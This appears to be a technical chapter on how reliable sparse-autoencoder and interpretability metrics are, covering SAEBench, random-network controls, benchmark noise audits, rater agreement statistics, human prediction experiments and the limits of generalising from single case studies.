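The fourth number, the auto-interpretability score, is meant to measure whether people could understand the latents. In the usual procedure:

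1. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description.
2. It, or another model, receives the description and new texts, some of which activate the latent.
3. It predicts which ones do.
4. The score is the share of correct predictions, or an AUROC.

If the description is "text about cooking", and the judge picks out four of the five active texts but also one of the five inactive ones, eight of its ten predictions are correct and the score is 0.8. In a variant called detection, the judge looks for texts that contain an activating token. In another, called fuzzing, it sees texts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the activating ones.

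### What SAEBench adds

*SAEBench* combines loss recovered and auto-interpretability with six other metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that can use only a few latents recognises a known concept, such as French text |
| Absorption | How often a latent misses cases that narrower latents have taken over |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing certain latents removes knowledge of biology and spares other knowledge |
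| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, but not its language |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one profession harms only the classifier for that profession |

*SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the usual trade-off between L0 and reconstruction was a poor guide to scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested groups, reconstruct activations slightly worse than some other designs, but at the usual levels of L0 they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They were also the only design that got better at separating concepts as the number of latents grew. A researcher who looked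 only at reconstruction would probably have rejected them.

The benchmark does not combine its eight metrics into a single score because its developers thought any weighting would be arbitrary. They also warned that it may miss what researchers learn by inspecting latents manually. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

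### The same scores from a random transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised-network control to these scores. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model,
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights,
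- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept,
- the model as it was before its first training step, and
- a trained model that receives a new random embedding every time a token occurs, so that "cat" never looks the same twice.

The last version is a control for the scoring procedure. No description of the text can predict the activations of its latents, so the judge should do no better than chance.

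For the largest model, the judge did about as well on latents from the random networks as on latents from the trained one, and performed close to chance on the control. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that auto-interpretability scores could be used to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and random networks. Loss recovered can't be compared in this way, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

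Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents from random networks were simpler, and measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For each latent they added up the activation on each token across its top-activating examples. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

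| Network | Auto-interpretability, largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random | Similar | Generally lower, and doesn't rise in the same way |
| Control with changing embeddings | Near chance | High throughout |

Many latents from random networks therefore probably just detect a particular token. Their descriptions are accurate and easy for a judge to use, but provide almost no information about what the network learned. The control also shows that high entropy alone isn't a good sign, because a latent that fires unpredictably on everything has high entropy too. Only the trained network had both high scores and latents that became less tied to single tokens.

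Heap and colleagues' results show that a high average auto-interpretability score doesn't establish that an SAE has found features the network learned, although this is a common inference. Their study covers one family of models, with 100 latents sampled from each SAE, and they call the entropy measure preliminary. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

### Noise, and measuring the wrong thing

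A metric can be unreliable because its results vary each time it is run or because it consistently measures the wrong thing. Chanin (2026) tested six of the *SAEBench* evaluations for both problems in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Chanin also helped develop *SAEBench*.

To measure noise, he scored the same SAE five times and changed only the random seed. If the standard deviation of the five scores is $s$, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level:

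| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Auto-interpretability is quite precise by this standard, but a single TPP comparison is nearly useless, because the difference between two scores has to be almost as large as the score itself to be meaningful.

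To find out whether the metrics measure the right thing, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on them and checked whether those that recovered the true features better also scored higher. Perfect agreement between the two rankings gives a correlation of 1:

| Metric | Setting | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 latents | +0.87 |
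| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 latents removed | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower with 500 latents removed. Even with 10 removed, the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing was much better, but when the task was to recognise a single feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their true quality varied widely.

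Chanin then tracked real SAEs as they trained on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends abandoning both metrics.

Averaging over many seeds makes a noisy metric more precise, but it would not fix SCR with 500 latents, because that score goes down as SAEs improve.

The hardest test was also the most realistic, because researchers usually compare a new SAE with a similar one. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the four variants clearly enough to rule out chance. On several of the others, including SCR at its standard setting, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The metrics ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar orders (average rank correlation 0.44), but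 their rankings of similar SAEs hardly agreed (0.08).

Four of the seven successful metrics measure reconstruction, which *SAEBench* had found does not reliably predict results on other metrics. So most of the metrics that can detect small improvements are not the ones people care about. The other three successful metrics were two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets and one part of RAVEL.

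In another control, Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE's latents, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but contributed an unrelated direction to the reconstruction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing hardly changed, because neither metric uses the directions. SCR is a worse metric than auto-interpretability overall, but it did detect the change, falling from 0.208 to about zero.

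Chanin also replaced the SAE with a random one that had the same L0. The random SAE scored 0.694 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.790 for the trained SAE, and 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858. The trained SAE is clearly better, but someone who saw only the 0.744 might think the random one had learned something. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which random baselines matched trained SAEs on auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The two results are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the studies built their random baselines differently.

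These results come from one preprint, and some are more reliable than others. The noise figures are simple to check, and Chanin's own runs came within about 0.01 of nearly all the published *SAEBench* scores he compared them with. The tests on artificial data are less secure, because nobody knows how closely such data resembles a language model. When he varied the data, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. The comparison of similar variants covers one language model and three training runs per variant, so the count of seven could change in a larger study.

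The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but doesn't refute it. SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they did best. That leaves sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, the last of which Chanin did not test.

### Tests to run before trusting a metric

These audits suggest a set of tests for any interpretability metric, including one that a researcher has just invented for a single study:

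| Test | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Score the same thing several times with different seeds | Noise: small differences mean nothing |
| Train each of several similar variants more than once and compare the gaps between variants with the gaps between runs | Too little sensitivity for the comparison people want to make |
| Score a random network, a random SAE or a random circuit of the same size | The score is partly a reward for something that needs no learning |
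| Break the part that the claim is about | The metric ignores that part |
| Score a case with a known answer | The metric measures something else |
| Follow the score during training | A steady fall suggests that it measures something else |
| Change settings that shouldn't matter, such as the order of averaging | The ranking depends on arbitrary choices |
| Look at the scores of individual inputs | A good average may hide large errors in both directions |

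The first test needs no new model and often takes only a few hours, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it. A researcher evaluating one circuit can also do much of the rest with little extra work, by scoring a few random circuits of the same size, repeating the evaluation with a second type of ablation, and plotting the score for every prompt.

Whether a metric is reliable enough depends on the claim it is used to support. Auto-interpretability scores, for example, are precise enough to compare how easily a judge can describe the latents of two SAEs trained on the same model, but they can't show that the model learned or uses the features described.

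Known answers are the hardest to obtain. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists the fidelity of proxies as an open problem. Artificial data and compiled networks have known answers but may be unlike real models. Descriptions of well-studied circuits in real models are incomplete, as the search for missing components in GPT-2 showed. They are also public, so an AI system asked to discover one of these circuits by experiment may give the correct answer from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit from published work, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic.

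## Checking scores by inspection and turning judgement into scores

Researchers can also check a metric by reading the results that scored well. In early 2024, a team at Anthropic did this with a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE), found a fault, and rejected the SAE despite its good scores. By August the fault had disappeared, and the team could only guess why.

### The tanh penalty

Standard SAE training uses an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's activation. The penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and should have an activation of 3. If the penalty has a weight of 1, training favours the activation x that minimises (3 − x)² + x, which is 2.5. Anthropic's researchers came to believe that this shrinkage was partly why their SAEs recovered less loss than they had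 hoped.

In the February instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), they describe replacing the L1 penalty with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

where $x$ is the latent's activation and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. A faint activation therefore costs about $Ax$, the same as under an L1 penalty of weight $A$. A strong one costs about $A/B$ however strong it is, so training has no reason to shrink it. With $A = B = 1$, the latent in the example settles at 2.995.

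The new SAEs had better combinations of L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to latents that fired very often, in the worst cases on more than 10% of inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, latents typically fired on only between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens.

L0 could not have revealed this, because it is the sum, over all latents, of the share of inputs on which each one fires. Twenty latents that each fire on 10% of inputs add 2 to L0, and so do 2,000 latents that each fire on 0.1%. A histogram of firing frequencies shows the difference, but someone has to suspect that frequency matters before they plot it.

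The team tried a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ and several small changes to the architecture, but none of them helped. One theory was that SAEs need a penalty on strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also remove the frequent latents. It did not, and the team put the idea aside.

Olah and Jermyn then cited this episode in their argument against trusting summary statistics. Jermyn had worked on the penalty himself.

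A few months later, Anthropic tested two other designs that reduce shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep only the K most active latents on each input, and gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Both gave better reconstructions at a similar L0, and both had more latents that fire often. A standard SAE with an L0 of 38 had 360 latents that fired on more than 0.1% of inputs, while a gated one with an L0 of 37 had 4,998. But when the team rated 100 latents blind, it found no discernible difference between designs. Very frequent latents looked like a serious problem only in SAEs with many active latents per input. With K = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. The team now thought that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large SAEs with few active latents.

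The August instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a new test of the tanh penalty. This time the SAEs trained with the penalty had about as many very frequent latents as the other new designs, and these latents were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that changes to its general training procedure had caused the different result, but it had not run the ablations to show which change was responsible.

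The February SAEs still show that L0 and loss recovered can both improve while the latents get worse. They do not show that a tanh penalty makes latents uninterpretable, because the search for a fix covered only part of the training procedure. It is also unclear how much the latents later improved and how much the team's judgement of them changed, since by the summer the team had become less worried about frequent latents in general. The February note doesn't give the number of latents inspected or a scale for judging them, so nobody can compare its judgement with the one in August. That is normal for a note that Anthropic asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, but other people should be able to repeat a judgement that is meant to overrule a metric.

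### Writing the judgement down

Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement, so they turned the judgement into a score. Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one he formed an interpretation and then gave points:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the most strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
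| How well the tokens that the latent or neuron makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point item applies only when the item before it doesn't get full marks. Jermyn scored 412 bands of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for bands from latents and 0 for bands from neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

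A small bias could not produce a gap that large. Still, Jermyn was an author of the paper and had helped write the rubric. An experienced rater can also sometimes guess from the examples whether they come from a neuron. Because there was only one rater, we can't tell whether someone else would have given the latents 12 or 8. The team considered a latent quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

The choice of rubric items can decide the result. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison on a transformer with shuffled weights, the median automated score was higher for the random network's latents than for the trained one's. Many of the random network's latents just detected a single token, as Heap and colleagues later suspected was happening in larger models. Jermyn's ratings favoured the trained network, partly because the rubric includes points for sensible effects on the output,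 which latents in a random network don't have. Without those items, the human ratings might also have wrongly favoured the random network.

Drawing latents at random prevents cherry-picking only within the pool researchers draw from. Bricken and colleagues first excluded 460 of their 4,096 latents that never or almost never fired. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes scoring 100 random latents for each method, drawn only from those that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. Both exclusions may be sensible, but if a filter removes half the latents and raters find 80% of the rest clear, as few as 40% of all the SAE's latents could be clear.

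A study that finds no difference may also have sampled too few latents to detect one. Suppose raters judge 50 latents from each of two SAEs and call 70% of each set interpretable. The true difference could still be as large as 18 percentage points in either direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares designs on 25 latents each, with two language models as blinded judges, and reports that one compressed SAE is statistically indistinguishable from the uncompressed baseline. With so few latents, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate loss of interpretability. The study did match the samples by how often the latents fire, so that a design with many frequent latents would not look worse for that reason alone.

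Blinding raters to the method or network an example came from can conflict with showing them the whole range of activations. In Anthropic's comparison of TopK and gated SAEs, raters could have identified the SAE from a recognisable pattern in its faintest activations. The team hid these activations to keep the ratings blind, so the ratings covered only the part of the range where latents usually look cleanest.

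### Measuring agreement between raters

Adding raters helps only if they work separately. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random latents per SAE together, so readers can't tell how often they would have disagreed. They expected errors in both directions, such as overconfident interpretations of latents with several uses and failures to spot features that were too abstract.

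In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters divided up 150 latents from one language model, so only one person judged each latent. Using several raters reduces the influence of any one person's habits on the average. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs and found three designs about equally interpretable. To measure agreement, however, at least two people must judge the same latents.

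Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 latents are interpretable:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 60 | 10 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 latents, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Some of this would happen even if they ignored the latents. Each says yes 70% of the time, so by chance both would say yes on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of latents and no on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

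$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 100 latents, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.34 and 0.71.

Two raters can also reach the same raw agreement without ever agreeing on which latents are bad. If both say yes to 80 of 100 latents, and each alone says yes to 10 of the remaining 20, they still agree on 80%. But each now says yes 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11.

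More categories have the opposite effect. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged 40 interpretations of latents without seeing an automated system's scores. They agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether an interpretation was plausible enough to pass (kappa 0.83). When they had to choose among several relation labels, they agreed on only 70%, but kappa was still 0.58. That is higher than in the example above, where the raters agreed on 80%, because with several labels the two researchers would have matched by chance only about 29% of the time.

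A low kappa, which means that raters agree little more than they would by chance, is easy to explain away. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of a generative network on seven qualities, such as comprehensibility and correctness, and kappa was practically zero. The paper attributes this to consistent differences in how strictly people with different expertise use the scale, and notes that 78% of paired ratings were within one point of each other. That figure is weak evidence of agreement, because raters who picked at random among three neighbouring scores would also be within one point of each other 78% of the time. They would give identical scores 33% of the time, compared with 32% for the real raters. The paper's explanation could be right, but checking it would at least require testing whether strict and lenient raters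 ranked the explanations in a similar order.

Researchers should also measure agreement when a language model replaces the human rater. *C²R* (2026) had three people do the same task as a language model, predicting when 30 latents would be active. Their predictions matched the model's in 97.3% of cases, but the scores calculated from the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.74. The correlation probably better indicates whether the model can replace people, since two judges who both predict "inactive" most of the time will match on most texts.

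High agreement between raters shows that the rubric is clear enough for different people to apply it in the same way, but it doesn't show that their interpretation is correct. Two raters who see the same twenty top-activating examples can be misled in the same way. The interpretation needs a separate test, such as checking a prediction it makes.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A prediction has a right answer, so the experimenter doesn't have to ask whether an explanation seems good. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as the share of predictions people get right with an explanation minus the share they get right without it.

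Some of the best experiments of this kind are about feature visualisation, the technique that produced the image of a curve for unit 3b:379. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the technique on the same network, InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very little. They then had to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either optimised images or ordinary photographs from a dataset.

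Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people.

Borowski and colleagues also compared units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference. This is weak evidence that published examples may not be much more interpretable than typical units, because the experiment was small and most answers were already correct, which left little room to show a difference.

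Neither result shows that participants understood the units. Someone who mistook 3b:379 for a clock detector could still choose correctly whenever one of the new photographs contained a clock. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants found the right image. Participants also differed greatly in how intuitive they found the optimised images.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a greyish square of average colour covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a dog's eyes, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the dog's back, and someone who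 thinks the unit responds to whole dogs may choose the wrong copy.

| References shown | Which photograph activates the unit? | Which patch leaves the unit more active? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

In the second task, the optimised images had an explanation utility of only about 7 percentage points, and photographs did just as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was correct 63% of the time, without any reference images. The two first authors did the task themselves and scored only 1–6 points higher than the participants, which suggests the participants weren't simply careless. Agreement between participants was modest, with an average kappa of at most 0.40.

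This result is evidence against the claim that optimised images are better than photographs at showing people what causes a unit to fire. It is weaker evidence about how useful optimised images are in a careful case study, because participants spent only a few seconds on each question, saw one type of evidence, and couldn't test a hypothesis with drawings the way the curve-detector team did. The patches also had a fixed size, so they often covered too much or too little of whatever the unit responds to.

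Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel returned to the simpler task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), where they compared nine image networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs again helped more than optimised images on all nine networks.

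The most important result for case studies is that accuracy fell when the questions became slightly harder. At first, the two photographs in each question were among the most and least activating in the dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers then used photographs at the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than 99% of the others do. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with optimised images. The units that people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. Someone who can recognise a unit's strongest examples may therefore know little about its ordinary behaviour.

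These experiments cover older visualisation methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a newer one. In a blinded pilot study, four people and two language models rated sets of generated images for 100 random SAE latents. All six rated the new method higher than two other recent methods, and their descriptions agreed more closely for its images than for the others. But the raters judged whether the images had a clear common theme and did not predict a latent's response, so the study can't show that the theme matches what the latent responds to.

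Human experiments are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing each of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could develop automated replacements.

### Asking a language model to predict

Anthropic's August 2024 update describes two evaluations in which a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, replaces the human participant. The model is given the latent's activating examples directly, as people in the image experiments were given reference images. In the standard auto-interpretability score, the judge is given a written description instead.

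The contrastive evaluation starts from a list of about a hundred concepts, such as sarcasm, chairs and survivorship bias. For each concept, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept. For chairs, they might be "He carried two chairs into the garden" and "He carried two tables into the garden". The researchers find latents that fire on only one of the sentences, and the judge has to work out which one from the latent's examples. The choice is easy if the examples all mention chairs, but if they mention every kind of furniture, the judge can only guess, because nothing in them explains why the latent didn't fire on the sentence about tables. The team wanted to measure this weakness, and often found latents that fired on one prompt but not on another to which their apparent meaning applied equally well.

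In the sort evaluation, the judge sees the strongest examples for two latents and one further example, then decides which latent is more likely to fire on it. A latent with several unrelated uses will do badly if its strongest examples show only one of them. The task can also reveal groups of latents that seem to mean the same thing but fire in different contexts. It is easier when the two latents concern unrelated subjects than when both concern, say, legal contracts.

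Guessing gives 50% in both evaluations. One version of the contrastive score gives more weight to strong activations, so errors on weak activations affect it less.

Before using these evaluations to compare SAEs, the team had to decide which of many candidate metrics to trust. It trained standard SAEs with different numbers of latents and different amounts of training, then plotted each metric against the evaluation loss (reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty). The team had a "strong prior" that a lower loss means better features, so it chose three metrics that improved reliably as the loss fell.

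This selection is partly circular. The team wanted the metrics because designs such as TopK improved L0 and reconstruction, but nobody could be sure that their latents were any better. The tanh episode had shown that the usual scores can improve while the latents get worse. A metric that tracked interpretability but disagreed with the loss would have been rejected, even though it might have been the one the team needed.

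The reasoning is only partly circular, however. The team selected the metrics using only standard SAEs that differed in size and training time, where the link between loss and quality was most plausible. The later comparison varied the design, so the metrics could have given different results from the reconstruction scores. Both rated all the new designs above the standard one, and the team warned against reading anything into the small differences among the new designs. The team also took this result as support for its method, but the support is weak because it had selected the metrics for their agreement with the loss.

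A more independent test would use SAEs that blinded raters have already ranked, including some with better loss but worse latents. The February tanh SAEs would be a good choice if they were still available. A metric that scored them above the L1 versions would repeat the original error.

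## What one case allows you to claim, and how to report it

Researchers who have thoroughly tested an interpretation of one unit usually want to generalize it. They can extend the claim to untested inputs, to other components of the same network, to the same network retrained from a different initialization, or to other models. Evidence for one of these extensions is only weak evidence for the others. A researcher who runs one attention head on 1,000 prompts has sampled 1,000 prompts but only one head, one training run and one model.

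### When a single case supports a general claim

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) argues that whether a researcher can generalise from a single case depends on the case and how the researcher chose it. Many social scientists learn that nobody can. As an example of that view, Flyvbjerg quotes a dictionary of sociology, according to which a case study can suggest hypotheses but can't provide reliable information about the wider class.

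His main example comes from physics. Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo imagined two equal weights falling side by side, and then the same two weights stuck together. On Aristotle's view, the joined object should fall faster than either weight did alone because it is twice as heavy. Galileo found this absurd and concluded that weight makes no difference. Doubts remained until the air pump let people drop a piece of lead and a feather in a vacuum, where they fall at the same speed. Nobody needed a random sample of objects, because lead and feathers differ so much that a rule covering both probably covers most things in between.

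In another example, John Goldthorpe and colleagues tested the idea that well-paid workers were losing their working-class identity. They chose Luton, an English industrial town with high wages, because the idea was most likely to be true there. They found a distinct working-class culture even in Luton, so the idea was probably false elsewhere too.

Luton was a most-likely case, where a failure counts heavily against a theory. It is a safer model for interpretability than the lead and feather example, which also assumes that lead behaves the same way everywhere. Copies of a network are just as uniform, so a finding about GPT-2 small is true of every downloaded copy. But heads, latents and retrained networks vary, so a finding about one may not hold for another. Researchers also rarely know what would make a head an extreme case, whereas a feather is obviously extreme among falling objects.

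Flyvbjerg says the choice of method should depend on the problem, and he doesn't reject large samples. Part of his argument doesn't apply to neural networks. He thinks social science has no predictive theories and probably never will, which makes knowledge of particular cases the best it can offer. Interpretability researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, so they have less excuse for stopping at one case.

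### From the tested inputs to other inputs

Suppose a researcher thinks a latent fires only on text about cooking. They draw 20 new inputs at random from those on which it fires, and the reading fits all of them. If the reading fails on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

The failure rate could therefore still be about 14% at 95% confidence, or one input in seven. Larger samples lower the limit slowly:

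| Random inputs, all of which fit | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For samples of 20 or more, dividing 3 by the number of inputs gives nearly the same answer. If one of the 20 inputs doesn't fit, the limit rises to about 22%.

The calculation does not apply to hand-picked inputs, because it assumes that every draw had the same chance of exposing a failure. Someone who picks 20 obvious recipes has avoided the inputs most likely to expose one, and the reading could fail on most of the others. Twenty sentences from one cookbook are also weaker evidence than twenty from different sources.

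Even a random sample supports a claim only about the data it came from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish. In an imaginary training set, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to write the masculine "el" could represent doctors, which would suggest a bias, or it could represent men. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would help distinguish the two readings, but 299 inputs drawn from the training set would not, because every one of them fits both. The paper also cites a refusal feature that researchers found with chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

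Claims are also limited when the method gives no answer for many inputs. Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight on roughly three quarters of their prompts. If they had found some mechanism in 80% of the remaining quarter, its share among all prompts could be anywhere from 20%, if it is absent from the other prompts, to 95%, if it is present in all of them. They also warn that even their successful cases reveal only a small fraction of what the model does. They still regard case studies as the best way to judge a method, just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries they make with it.

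They also show how to extend a single case without claiming too much. After tracing how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they replaced the latents for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places worked too, but places that were not US states needed a stronger injection. Readers learn more from this than from a statement that the mechanism "generalises", because they can see where the account starts to fit less well.

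### An attention head that passed three tests

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether a component's role on one prompt carries over to another prompt. The study used three language models with 7–8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five kinds of simple problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For selected attention heads, it asked four questions:

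1. Does ablating the head damage this kind of problem more than others?
2. Can a simple classifier read the requested computation from the head's activation?
3. After an ablation, does restoring the original activation on the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does copying the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt make the model add?

Qwen's clock-time problems looked like a favourable case. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which typically means the probability fell by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486, a factor of 1.6. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt reversed 82% of the drop on clock-time problems. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the head signals which operation to perform.

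When Quirke copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control, copying the activation from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the activation was carrying something general about the source prompt. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

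None of the heads in the study passed all four tests, although the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. The clock-time result is much like the Luton case, because the inference from "important, readable and repairable" to "carries the operation" failed even where conditions seemed to favour it.

It is less clear that the heads lack the role. The copied activation could represent addition but be overridden, because a subtraction prompt still contains the instruction to subtract and other heads can read it. A check on the method supports this possibility. A direction already known to represent a task raised Qwen's success at comparisons from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task. Quirke accepts that the failed transfers don't prove that no portable state exists.

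In a related experiment with sums such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, a direction that separated plus from minus never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts. Quirke reports an upper limit of 10.9% on its success rate. The formula above would give 8.9%, because Quirke used a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Authors should state which kind of interval they used.

### Other components, training runs and models

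Even components that a study groups together can have different functions. In Quirke's sets of five heads, some mattered while the model processed the prompt and others while it produced the answer, so a description of the first head would have been wrong for part of the set.

The latents a researcher finds in a model may depend on the SAE used. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's latents captured something that the smaller one lacked. Lin and Liu conclude that attributing causal behaviour to individual latents is unjustified. This seems too strong, since the other two thirds overlapped with what the smaller SAE had learned, and an intervention on a latent can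 have a real effect even if another SAE would divide the activations differently. But a researcher who wants to call a latent "the model's concept of cooking" should check whether an SAE of another size also contains it.

The same training procedure can also produce different mechanisms. As part of the stress test, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times to add and subtract single digits modulo 10, changing only the random seed. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a strong, compact state that switched the operation when moved to another prompt. Someone who studied only that network would have described it correctly but wrongly expected the same of the other two. The permutation networks varied similarly, since the best explanation so far gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of them.

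Most large language models exist in only one trained version, so researchers can't test whether a finding extends to other training runs. They should name the released model they studied and avoid claims about what training "leads networks to learn".

The evidence on other models is partly encouraging. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) concludes that findings about circuits hold up with further training and in larger models. How far a finding can carry over depends on its wording. "Head 9 in layer 9 copies the name" may have no meaning in a model with six layers, while "some late heads copy the name" can be true or false in any transformer. The broader claim still has to be tested in each new model, because researchers have to find the copying heads again.

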